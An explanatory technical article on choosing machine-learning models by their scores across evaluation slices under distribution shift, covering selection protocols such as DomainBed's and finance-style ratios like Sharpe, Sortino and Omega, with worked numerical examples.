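# Risk-adjusted model selection across evaluation slices and robustness to distribution shift

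## Choosing one model from its scores on several slices

In machine learning, model selection is the choice of one trained model from a set of candidates. Developers usually choose the candidate that scores highest on labelled data they have set aside. In risk-adjusted model selection, they score each candidate separately on several slices, which are named subsets of the evaluation data such as one hospital, region, year or demographic group. They then rank the candidates by a rule based on both how high each candidate's scores are and how much they differ across slices. Some of these rules come from finance, where investors weigh an asset's return against its variability.

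The main reason to compare models on several slices is distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained and validated a model and the data it receives in use. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical sepsis prediction model that does well and passes every check at the hospital that developed it, but is inaccurate at a second hospital. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings.

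One real case comes from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals, where the task is to tell whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports on a network trained on images from three of the hospitals. It classified 96.6% of held-out patches from those three correctly, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. That network had no pretraining, and models with large-scale pretraining seem to transfer better. *PRISM* (2026) tested how eight of them transferred between every pair of the five hospitals, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one. Average AUROC ranged from 0.849 for the weakest model to 0.995 for the strongest. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between "tumour" and "normal", so these figures do not convert into accuracies, but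 they do suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal.

### What selection can and cannot change

Candidate models can differ in architecture (the layout of the network), hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which developers fix before training) and checkpoint (a copy saved during a training run). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, count all three choices as model selection. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, generated 64 hyperparameter settings for each task in an image study. Repeating training with the same settings also yields different models, because training involves random numbers. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, trained one network on Camelyon17 with ten different random seeds. Its accuracy at the test hospital averaged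 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training data. Selection then picks one of the trained networks without changing it, so the result can be no better than the best candidate. If all 64 candidates fail on patients from rural clinics, no ranking rule can find one that works for those patients.

Training and selection are easy to confuse because the same formula can be used to train models or to choose among them. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared eight training methods on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. One of them, Variance Risk Extrapolation, minimises the training error plus the variance of that error across sites. A developer could instead train models in the ordinary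 way, compute the variance of each finished model's scores across sites, and penalise models with higher variance when choosing one. Zaveri stresses that applying a robust score to validation results is a different procedure from robustly optimising the training loss. Success with one is therefore weak evidence that the other will work.

### Familiar groups in new proportions, and domains nobody has seen

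A selection rule can suit one kind of distribution shift and fail on another. The most useful way to classify shifts for this purpose is from Koh and colleagues, who treat all data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution, and look at how the mixture changes between training and use.

In subpopulation shift, every group that the model meets in use also appears in the training data, and only the proportions change. Their example is a classifier of toxic online comments, with groups defined by the demographic identities that a comment mentions. Some of these groups are rare in the training data, and the aim is high accuracy on each of them. (Researchers tend to speak of groups when an attribute divides data from one source, and of domains when the subsets come from different sources, such as separate hospitals.)

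Subpopulation shift has a convenient arithmetic. Write sₖ for a model's accuracy on group k and pₖ for that group's share of the data in use. As long as the data within each group stay the same,

accuracy in use = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … , with the shares adding up to 1.

Suppose a model gets 90% of cases right in a majority group and 60% in a minority group. With an 80/20 split its accuracy is 84%, and with an even split it is 75%. Whatever the split, accuracy stays between 60% and 90%. A developer who knows the future proportions should weight the slice scores by them. Otherwise, the lowest slice score still gives a floor for accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) express this as an optimisation problem in *Change is Hard*, where the best model under the least favourable proportions is the one with the smallest error on its worst group. In their tests, selecting by overall accuracy gave worst-group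 accuracy that averaged 15 points below that of the best available choice.

None of this arithmetic covers a new domain. The sum has no term for a sixth hospital, and accuracy there can fall below the lowest slice score or rise above the highest. In the Camelyon17 experiment of Koh and colleagues, the network averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from its three training hospitals, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth, which they had chosen because its images looked the most different. To check that the fifth hospital's images were not simply harder, they added one of its ten slides to the training data, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Applying a rule based on variation between known domains to a new domain therefore requires the further assumption that the new domain differs from the known ones in much the same way as they differ from each other.

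How plausible that is depends on what changes. Butler and colleagues describe the standard types of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. Under label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but its signs stay the same. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, for instance after doctors revise a treatment protocol. Reweighting old data can sometimes imitate the first two. It did not help the hypothetical sepsis model, because the second hospital's measurements needed recalibrating. Butler and colleagues note that in healthcare several of these changes usually happen together.

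Many real problems also combine new proportions with new domains. One of the WILDS datasets consists of satellite images from five world regions. The same regions appear in training and testing, but the test images come from later years. Scores by region and scores by year would therefore measure different aspects of a model's performance. The terms are not entirely settled either. Yang and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" even when an attribute is completely absent from the training data, though for a selection rule that case looks much more like a new domain.

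### Where the scores come from

Researchers call the domains available at selection time source domains, and the unseen domain where the model will be used the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguished three protocols for scoring candidate models and released them with DomainBed, a testbed on which well-tuned ordinary training performed about as well as specialised methods. They argued that selecting hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, and that solving it requires an assumption about how the target relates to the sources. Each protocol makes a different assumption.

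Pooled source validation is the simplest selection method. Developers split each source domain into training and validation parts, train on the training parts, and keep the candidate with the highest accuracy on the combined validation parts. This makes sense if the target resembles the sources, and it needs only one training run per candidate. According to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensor data, most studies in that field use it. However, a single pooled score doesn't show how accuracy varies across slices, and a large hospital can count for more than a small one. Applying a risk-adjusted rule requires a separate validation score for each source domain.

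*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that ordinary cross-validation on source data is biased under covariate shift. It points to a 2007 method that corrects this bias by weighting each validation example according to how much more common its inputs are in the target than in the sources. Estimating the weights requires at least unlabelled target data, which developers may not have, and the weights correct only for a change in the inputs.

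Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation tries to simulate the shift to a new domain. With K source domains, developers train K models with the same hyperparameters, holding out a different domain each time, and average the models' accuracies on the held-out domains. They then retrain on all K domains with the hyperparameters that had the highest average. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, this method assumes that source and target domains are drawn from one larger population of domains, and that the goal is good expected performance over that population. If the source domains were five hospitals, for example, those five would have to be representative of hospitals in general.

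This protocol produces a separate score for every source domain, which a risk-adjusted rule needs, but it requires K training runs per candidate. *OoD-Bench* (2021) gives those extra runs as one reason for avoiding the method, and adds that with only two source domains each model loses a large part of its training data. Zaveri raises the further problem that each scored model is trained on one domain fewer than the model that is finally used. In a benchmark with four domains, one of them the target, the scored models learn from two domains and the final model from three. The protocol therefore ranks training recipes, and the final model takes its recipe's rank without being scored itself.

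Some studies compromise by reserving one whole domain for selection. Koh and colleagues used Camelyon17's fourth hospital this way, and Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on their clinical data alongside pooled validation. It needs only one run per candidate and tests each one on an unfamiliar source. But it gives up a domain that could have been used for training, and it bases selection on a single example of a shift. On Camelyon17, it gave better results than validation on the training hospitals. Even so, Koh and colleagues found that some models did well at both the training hospitals and the fifth hospital but could not be reliably identified from the training and validation data.

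Oracle selection chooses a model using labelled data from the target itself, so it assumes nothing about how the target relates to the sources. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time-series data, rules it out as a practical strategy because it needs those labels. It is useful as a diagnostic: when a source-based rule picks a poor model, the oracle result shows whether the rule missed a good candidate or there was none to pick. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited it to 20 evaluations on the target data per training method, one for each hyperparameter setting, and allowed only the final checkpoint. Under those limits, an oracle result can be too optimistic, because it uses target data, or too pessimistic, because it considers fewer options. It shows the best that selection could have achieved only among the candidates and checkpoints that were evaluated.

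*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that choosing a model by worst-group accuracy also amounts to oracle selection when the training method is advertised as needing no group labels, because the choice itself requires those labels.

Under subpopulation shift the problem is easier, because every group can be sampled. *WOODS* uses two rules in that case. One keeps the model with the best average validation score over all domains, and the other keeps the model whose worst domain score is highest. Both use the same validation scores but differ in the selection criterion, the rule that turns a model's slice scores into one number for ranking. Two careful developers with identical data can disagree about which criterion to use.

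### Three models and five slices

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Three models have accuracies, in percent, on the same five slices, which could be five hospitals. We assume the scores are exact and the slices are equally important.

| Model | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 66 | 86 | 10.2 |
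| B | 82 | 81 | 80 | 79 | 78 | 80 | 1.4 |
| C | 96 | 84 | 82 | 80 | 78 | 84 | 6.3 |

The standard deviation across slices measures how far a model's scores spread around their own mean. For model A the distances from the mean of 86 are 8, 6, 4, 2 and −20. Their squares add up to 520; dividing by the five slices gives a variance of 104, and the square root of that is 10.2. Slice 5 alone accounts for 400 of the 520. (Some authors divide by one less than the number of slices, which would raise all three standard deviations by the same 12% and leave their order unchanged.)

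Model A has the highest mean, two points above C and six above B. It beats both on slices 2, 3 and 4 but scores 12 points below both on slice 5. Model B has by far the smallest spread, with four points between its best and worst slices.

Model C scores at least as high as model B on every slice. It leads by 14, 3, 2 and 1 points on the first four slices and ties at 78 on the fifth, but the standard deviation of its scores is more than four times as large.

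## The case for selecting on average performance

Ranking by average accuracy picks model A. If the five slices are hospitals that will send equal numbers of patients, model A will classify 86 of every 100 patients correctly, more than either of the other models. That figure already includes A's poor result on slice 5, which lowers the mean from 91 to 86, so subtracting a penalty for variability arguably counts the same errors twice. If a mistake at the fifth hospital does more harm than a mistake elsewhere, the developer can give that hospital more weight in the average.

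Selecting on average performance also never picks a model that scores worse than another on every slice. Model C matches or beats model B on all five slices, so C's average is at least as high as B's for any nonnegative weights. A criterion that rewards a small spread can rank B above C, because B's scores are much closer together.

Average performance can also be estimated more precisely than worst-slice performance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of five slices, and each slice has 200 validation examples. The measured accuracy on each slice then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points. The mean of the five scores has a standard error of only 1.3 points, because independent errors partly cancel. The lowest of the five has a standard error of about 1.9 points and is also biased downward, averaging about 76.7%.

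This calculation only covers noise within slices, but five hospitals are also a small sample. A's lead over C on the five slices is −2, 8, 8, 8 and −12 points. If we treat these hospitals as random draws from a larger population, the mean lead of 2 points has a standard error of 4 (dividing by K − 1). The average is less noisy than the alternatives, but we still can't tell from it whether A or C would do better at a sixth hospital.

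### How much a better rule could gain

The best-known evidence for selecting on the average comes from DomainBed, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz designed it to answer a different question. In 2020, researchers claimed that many specialised training methods improved accuracy on new domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error, and gave each method the same networks and tuning budget.

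The first release had seven image datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, which are rotated in one and coloured in the other. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet vary the style of the image, from photographs to sketches or clip art. VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photos from cameras at four locations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each domain in turn, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains, in percent, averaged over the seven datasets.

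| How the model was chosen | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by as much as one point under any of the three protocols. Ordinary training scored 67.0% with pooled source validation and 68.9% with the oracle, so a perfect replacement for average source accuracy as the selection criterion would have gained about two points, subject to the limits on the oracle described earlier.

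Most of those two points come from two datasets. Oracle selection raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 6.5 points on Colored MNIST and by 5.5 on Terra Incognita. On the other five datasets the gain averaged less than 0.4 points, and on Office-Home oracle selection did slightly worse. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation's poor result also comes mostly from Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%.

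This evidence for the average is indirect, because DomainBed did not rank candidates by any rule that takes variability into account. Studies of checkpoint selection made that comparison in 2026. DomainBed's results do suggest that no selection rule could have improved performance much on most of these datasets.

The larger networks behind DomainBed's 2020 figures had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they saw any source domain. A later paper, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tested how much of the accuracy came from this pretraining by freezing the network and training only its last layer. On Office-Home, the frozen network reached 67.9% on hidden domains, while a fully retrained one reached 65.5%. With pretraining that used no category labels, the frozen network reached only 43.4%, while the fully retrained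 one reached 57.3%. Some of the accuracy in DomainBed therefore reflects the resemblance between ImageNet and the hidden domain, and is a poor measure of what the models learned from the source domains.

The same study questioned the oracle figures. DomainBed allowed a different choice of hyperparameters for each hidden domain, whereas a deployed model often has to work in several new domains at once. When one choice had to cover three hidden domains, the oracle's advantage shrank from 0.82 to 0.53 points on one set of DomainNet domains. On two sets from NICO++, a collection of photos grouped by background, it shrank from 1.26 to 0.72 and from 0.49 to 0.10. The study treats the oracle's advantage as leaked test information, which a good protocol should minimise. That advantage can also be read as how much a better selection rule could gain, in which case its shrinking strengthens the case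 for selecting on the average.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) offer a reason why average accuracy on familiar data might be enough. They trained models on one distribution, tested them on held-out data from that distribution and on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They used more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. The five training datasets were the standard photo collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, plus sets of satellite images, wildlife photos and rendered household objects.

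On both axes they applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches the scale near 100%. On this scale most of the plots were close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b.

R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. It was at least 0.995 when the shifted data came from attempts to recreate the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet test set, 0.990 when Miller and colleagues added artificial fog, and 0.975 for the rendered objects. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. Models often lost a lot of accuracy under the shift, but their ranking stayed the same.

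The satellite result matters most here because its shifted score was accuracy on the worst-performing region of the world, in images from later years. R² across 162 models was still 0.984, so someone who cared only about the worst region would have lost little by ranking those models by their accuracy on familiar data.

If the points lay exactly on a rising line, the two rankings would be identical and a second criterion could not improve the selection. In practice, a second criterion can help only by predicting which models fall above or below the line. With an R² of 0.99, scatter around the line is 1% of the total variance, and part of it is measurement noise that no criterion could predict.

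I would not put too much weight on that 1%, however, because R² depends on how varied the models are.

If shifted scores across all the models have a standard deviation of 1 on the transformed scale, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of √0.01, or 0.1. A developer usually chooses from a shortlist of good models, which differ far less than a random forest and a modern network do. If the scores predicted by the line have a standard deviation of only 0.1 within the shortlist, the scatter accounts for half of the variance there, and R² falls to 0.5. A tight line over thousands of models is therefore good evidence against picking a weak model for its stability, but much weaker evidence about how to choose between two strong ones.

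Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which the line appears. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ, scaled to length 1, has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift multiplies the centres by α, moves them a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. On the probit scale, the new accuracy is

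(α/γ) × (old accuracy on the probit scale) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is small, of order 1/√d. The remaining terms give a line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops to 91.9% and one with 84.1% drops to 75.8%.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the candidate models learned. For example, if the models differ in how much they rely on staining colour and the new hospital stains its slides differently, then θ·Δ is no longer small and varies from model to model.

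That may be part of what happens on the Camelyon17 lymph-node images, where Miller and colleagues found no clear line. Among models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Wildlife photos were an intermediate case, with an R² of 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. The simple model predicts this improvement, because its linear relationship holds if the shift only rescales the existing pattern of variation.

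### When the highest average picks the wrong model

Selecting on average performance fails on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset. In the original version, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can score at most 75%. Each digit also has a colour, which matches the label 90% of the time in one source domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the target domain.

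| Rule the model learns | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source average | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Use the colour | 90 | 80 | 85 | 10 |

Selecting on average source accuracy picks the colour rule by ten points, and more validation data would only make that choice more certain. Selecting on the lower of the two source scores makes the same mistake, since the colour rule's lower score is 80 and the alternative's is 75. The only sign of a problem in the source scores is that the colour rule's accuracy differs between the two domains.

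DomainBed's results on this dataset fit that explanation. With pooled source validation, all nine training methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%, averaged over the three choices of hidden domain. With oracle selection, the score for Invariant Risk Minimization, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, rose from 51.8% to 70.2%, so better models were available that source validation had not selected.

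Selecting on average performance can fail even without a cue that reverses completely, which defenders of the average can fairly call unrealistic. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, meaning inputs irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data negatively correlated. Then choosing the best model on familiar data tends to pick a bad one for the shifted data. For a linear classifier, they prove a lower bound on the error under shift and state which conditions on the noise and nuisance features make that bound large. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often real datasets meet the conditions.

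A positive correlation can also hide failures within the new domain. Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes work that Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues at MIT presented in December 2025. They trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them to data from another. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searched the new data for examples that the most accurate models tended to get wrong. According to Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. In chest X-rays, models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest).

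The upper figure is possible even for a model that is best on average. Suppose one model scores 99% on a quarter of patients and 80% on the rest, while another scores 60% and 83% on the same two groups. The first has the higher average, 84.75% against 77.25%, but is worse for three-quarters of patients.

The average still picked the right model if the goal is the fewest errors at the second hospital, but it concealed the problem if the goal is to avoid harming any identifiable group of patients. The numbers also partly reflect selection, because OODSelect looks for the subsets where the ranking no longer holds. The researchers excluded the examples that models misclassified most, so that they would not mistake difficulty for a reversed ranking. Still, the search needs labels from the new setting, so a developer with only source data could not have run it. A rule based on variability would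 help that developer only if the source slices happened to separate the affected patients.

### Keeping the average and correcting the weights

A defender of the average can concede many of these failures but argue that the developer averaged over the wrong mixture of data and should estimate the right one before giving up on averages.

In the example with three models, if slice 5 has a weight of w and the other four slices share the rest equally, A's average is 66w + 91(1 − w) and C's is 78w + 85.5(1 − w). These are equal when w is about 0.31. The developer should choose C if more than about 31% of future patients resemble those in slice 5, and A otherwise. This choice requires no penalty for variability, and B never has the highest average.

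Mandoline, an evaluation method that Mayee Chen, Karan Goel and colleagues published in 2021, estimates such weights from unlabelled target data. Users write short rules, called slicing functions, that mark whether an example has some property they expect to change, such as whether a photo was taken at night. Mandoline compares how often these properties occur in the labelled validation data and in the target data, then reweights the validation examples to match, much as pollsters reweight respondents by age or region. Comparing a few properties is much easier than estimating how likely every possible image is under each distribution. The method also allows for rules that overlap or contain errors.

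The estimate is reliable only if, within each combination of properties, the model is about as accurate on the target data as on the validation data. Reweighting can correct for night photos becoming more common, but if a new camera makes every night photo blurrier, the estimated accuracy will be wrong even though the weights are right.

When data drift over time, the slices are periods, and the developer must decide how many past periods to average over. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) splits the error in comparing two models into error from stale data, which grows with the length of the window, and error from limited data, which shrinks with it. If performance moves by at most D per period and each period provides one observation, the total error is roughly kD + 1/√k for a window of k periods. The best k is proportional to D^(−2/3),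 so when drift is eight times faster, the best window is a quarter as long.

Developers rarely know D, so the method estimates both sources of error from the data. For each window, it compares the average difference between the two models with the same average over every shorter window. Any disagreement too large to be noise counts as evidence that the older data are stale. The method chooses the window with the lowest estimated total error, keeps the model that does better on it, and repeats this in a knockout tournament until one model is left. Comparing the models on the same examples also helps, because a difficult month worsens both models' results and subtraction removes much of the shared effect.

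On real data, the adaptive method came close to the best fixed window without beating it. For apartment prices in Dubai, its mean squared error was 0.071, while fixed windows ranged from 0.069 for four months to 0.095 for 256 months. In a second task, estimating the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, its error was 0.0024, against 0.0017 for a 64-week window and 0.0067 for a single week. The advantage is that developers don't have to know beforehand which window length works best.

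In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied a refined version to the returns of 17 US industry portfolios. Each month, their procedure chose among linear models and random forests trained on different amounts of history. The figures below are from the August 2026 revision of the paper, which was first released in December 2025. R² here measures the reduction in squared error compared with always forecasting a return of zero, so a negative R² means the predictions were worse than that forecast.

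| Validation data used to choose the model | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive window | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

Over the full period, the adaptive window improved on the best fixed window by 14%, from 0.043 to 0.049. Capponi and colleagues emphasise the gains in recessions, but the gain was large only in the 1990 recession, which covers five months. In the other two, the best fixed window came within 0.002 of the adaptive one. The more persuasive finding is that a different fixed window was best in each recession: 32 months in 1990, 128 months in 2001 and all history in 2007–09. An investor who had used any one of them throughout would have done noticeably worse in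 at least one recession.

Both repairs depend on information about the target. Mandoline needs unlabelled examples from it, and adaptive windows need recent labelled data from a process that changes gradually enough for those data to remain relevant. A developer preparing a model for an unknown hospital may have neither, and hospitals have no natural order that would make the latest one the most relevant. The developer could then assume the least favourable weights, which leads back to selecting by worst-group accuracy.

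## The case for performance ratios taken from finance

If the five slices in the example are hospitals, a hospital group that deploys model A will have one site where a third of the results are wrong. It may have to pay for a second reader there or tell staff to ignore the system. Model A's average accuracy includes the errors at that site but not these further consequences. The argument for risk-adjusted ratios is that unreliability harms users beyond the harm from the errors themselves, so a developer should measure a model's performance per unit of risk.

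Investors have compared funds by ratios of return to risk since the 1960s. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) argues for comparing economic forecasts the same way. Its example is a model that beats a benchmark by 15% on average but fails badly in the 2008 financial crisis or the inflation surge of 2022. A central bank welcomes quarters in which a model does better than expected, but it cannot tolerate a severe failure, so the 15% average overstates the model's value to the bank.

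### What each measure counts as risk

The measures below compare a model's scores with a reference level, which corresponds to the return on a safe asset in finance. A slice's excess is the model's score on that slice minus the reference level. Its shortfall is the amount by which the score falls below the reference level, or zero if it doesn't.

| Measure | Definition | What counts as risk |
|---|---|---|
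| Sharpe ratio | Mean excess ÷ standard deviation of the scores | Any distance from the model's own mean, up or down |
| Information ratio | Mean lead over a benchmark model ÷ standard deviation of that lead | An uneven lead over the benchmark |
| Sortino ratio | Mean excess ÷ square root of the average squared shortfall | Scores below the reference level, especially far below it |
| Omega ratio | Total excess on slices above the reference level ÷ total shortfall on slices below it | Scores below the reference level, in proportion to the shortfall |
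| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall in the running total of excesses from an earlier peak | A run of bad results |

For the three example models, four of these columns show a Sharpe or Sortino ratio and one shows Omega, with the reference level in the heading.

| Model | Mean | Sharpe, 70 | Sharpe, 80 | Sortino, 80 | Omega, 80 | Sharpe, 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 1.57 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 3.14 | −0.39 |
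| B | 80 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −7.07 |
| C | 84 | 2.21 | 0.63 | 4.47 | 11 | −0.95 |

With a reference level of 70, the Sharpe ratio puts model B far ahead, although B has the lowest mean and C matches or beats it on every slice. C's mean excess over the reference level is 14 points and B's is 10, a factor of 1.4, but C's standard deviation is 4.5 times B's. The ratio favors the model with the lower mean whenever the other model's standard deviation is larger by a greater factor than its mean excess is.

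Most of C's spread comes from its best score, 96 on slice 1, which is 12 points above its mean and accounts for 144 of the 200 points of squared deviation. The Sortino ratio doesn't penalize this score because its denominator counts only shortfalls below a reference level. With a reference level of 80, C's excesses are 16, 4, 2, 0 and −2, and only the last is a shortfall. The denominator is √(4/5), or 0.89, and the ratio is 4/0.89, or 4.47. Model A has one shortfall of 14 points, which gives a denominator of 6.3 and a ratio of 0.96.

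The Omega ratio uses the same shortfalls without squaring them. Gains minus shortfalls equal the total excess, so Omega equals 1 plus the mean excess divided by the average shortfall, which for C is 1 + 4/0.4 = 11. The difference from Sortino matters when a developer compares one very bad hospital with several mediocre ones. A 10-point shortfall at one of five hospitals and a 2-point shortfall at all five give Omega the same denominator, but Sortino's denominator is more than twice as large in the first case.

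Neither ratio can rank models that never fall below the reference level, because the denominator is zero for each of them. At a level of 70, B and C have no shortfalls, so the developer learns only that both models passed.

The information ratio replaces the fixed level with another model's score on each slice. Suppose the hospital group already uses model B. Model A's lead over B is 12, 11, 10, 9 and −12 points, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 9.1, so its information ratio is 0.66. Model C's lead is 14, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and its ratio is 0.78. Subtracting B's score removes any difficulty the two models share, so a hospital with harder cases doesn't by itself count against the new model.

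Maximum drawdown requires slices in a meaningful order, such as successive months. With a reference level of 80, model B's excesses are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The running total climbs to 3 and falls back to 0, a drawdown of 3 points. With the same results in the order −1, 2, −2, 1, 0, the largest drop would be 2. This difference matters for successive months because a long bad spell may do more harm than scattered bad months. Hospitals have no such order, so their drawdown would depend on how someone happened to list them.

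### The reference level decides the winner

Model B has the highest Sharpe ratio when the reference level is below 78.8, C when it is between 78.8 and 80.7, and A when it is above 80.7. Raising the reference level by less than two points can therefore change the selected model from B, which has the lowest average, to A, which has the highest.

Leaving out the reference level doesn't help, because dividing the mean by the standard deviation implicitly sets the level to zero. B's ratio is then 57, C's is 13 and A's is 8. The further the level lies below all the models' scores, the less the differences between their means matter, until the ranking depends almost entirely on which model has the smallest spread.

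In finance the reference level is less arbitrary, because an investor can look up the interest rate on a safe asset and invest at that rate. The strongest justification for the Sharpe ratio is that an investor can also borrow at that rate. If B were a fund with an average return of 10 points above the safe rate, an investor could borrow 40 cents for every dollar of their own and invest it all in B. The average return would rise to 14 points above the safe rate, the same as C's, with a standard deviation of only 2.0, against C's 6.3. Someone who can borrow should therefore prefer the fund with the higher ratio, however low its return. A hospital has no similar way to raise a model's accuracy, so if it deploys B it gets 80% accuracy regardless of B's ratio.

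The most serious defect appears when the reference level is above the models' means. At a level of 90, all three Sharpe ratios are negative (A −0.39, C −0.95, B −7.07), and the order from the first column of ratios is reversed. Dividing a negative number by a smaller spread makes the result more negative, so greater variability now raises a model's ratio. For example, if two hypothetical models both average 86 and have standard deviations of 2 and 10, their ratios are −2 and −0.4, and the more variable model ranks higher.

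The Sortino ratio has the same problem for the same reason. Omega has it too, though less obviously. When the mean excess is negative, a larger average shortfall with the same mean raises Omega towards 1.

If the reference level is a real alternative, such as a current system with 90% accuracy at every hospital, a negative ratio is a clear reason to keep the current system. Negative ratios are no use for ranking candidates, however, so the choice is harder when the reference level is a target that no candidate reaches and the developer still has to choose one.

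The defect also appears in a real benchmark, Prophet Arena, which tests how well language models forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 23 models, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, on 1,367 real events that were listed on a prediction market and ended before 11 October 2025. Each model gave probabilities for the events, and the paper simulated one-dollar bets, buying "yes" when the model's probability was above the market's and "no" when it was below. Because returns varied widely from event to event, the paper added a Sharpe ratio to get a more stable comparison, measuring variability over events and using not betting as the reference.

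Every Sharpe ratio was negative, including the one for the market's own probabilities. The top-ranked model, OpenAI's o3, had −0.0131, and the lowest value was −0.1842. All of them therefore lost money on average, and a model that lost the same amount more erratically would have ranked higher. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best average return, getting back 98.2 cents per dollar, but ranked 14th by Sharpe ratio. This low rank is not evidence that its bets were riskier. Part of the difference between its two ranks may also come from averaging, because the return is an average over individual questions and an event can contain many of them.

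### Ratios with other kinds of risk

Several researchers have borrowed the Sharpe ratio for problems where the risk is something other than a spread of scores across slices. Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The Sharpe predictor for fairness in machine learning*, put unfairness in the denominator. Their "Sharpe predictor" is the model that maximises

(reference loss − model's loss) / unfairness,

where loss is the average prediction error. They tested it on Adult Income, a dataset of 45,222 people in which the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Unfairness there meant the gap between men and women in how often the model predicts a high income, which they approximated in training by the squared covariance between gender and the model's output. A model could therefore be equally accurate for men and women and still count as risky.

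Liu and Vicente trained a logistic regression on 5,000 randomly chosen people and evaluated it on the rest. The experiment confirmed that the Sharpe predictor lies on the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and fairness. It did not test robustness to shift, because a random split gives both sets the same distribution.

Their proof is short. If another model had both a lower loss and less unfairness than the selected one, its numerator would be larger and its denominator smaller. Its ratio would then be higher, which contradicts the selected model having the highest ratio. This argument holds only if the numerator is positive. When performance is below the reference level, the numerator is negative, and less unfairness can make the ratio worse, just as less variability did in the example.

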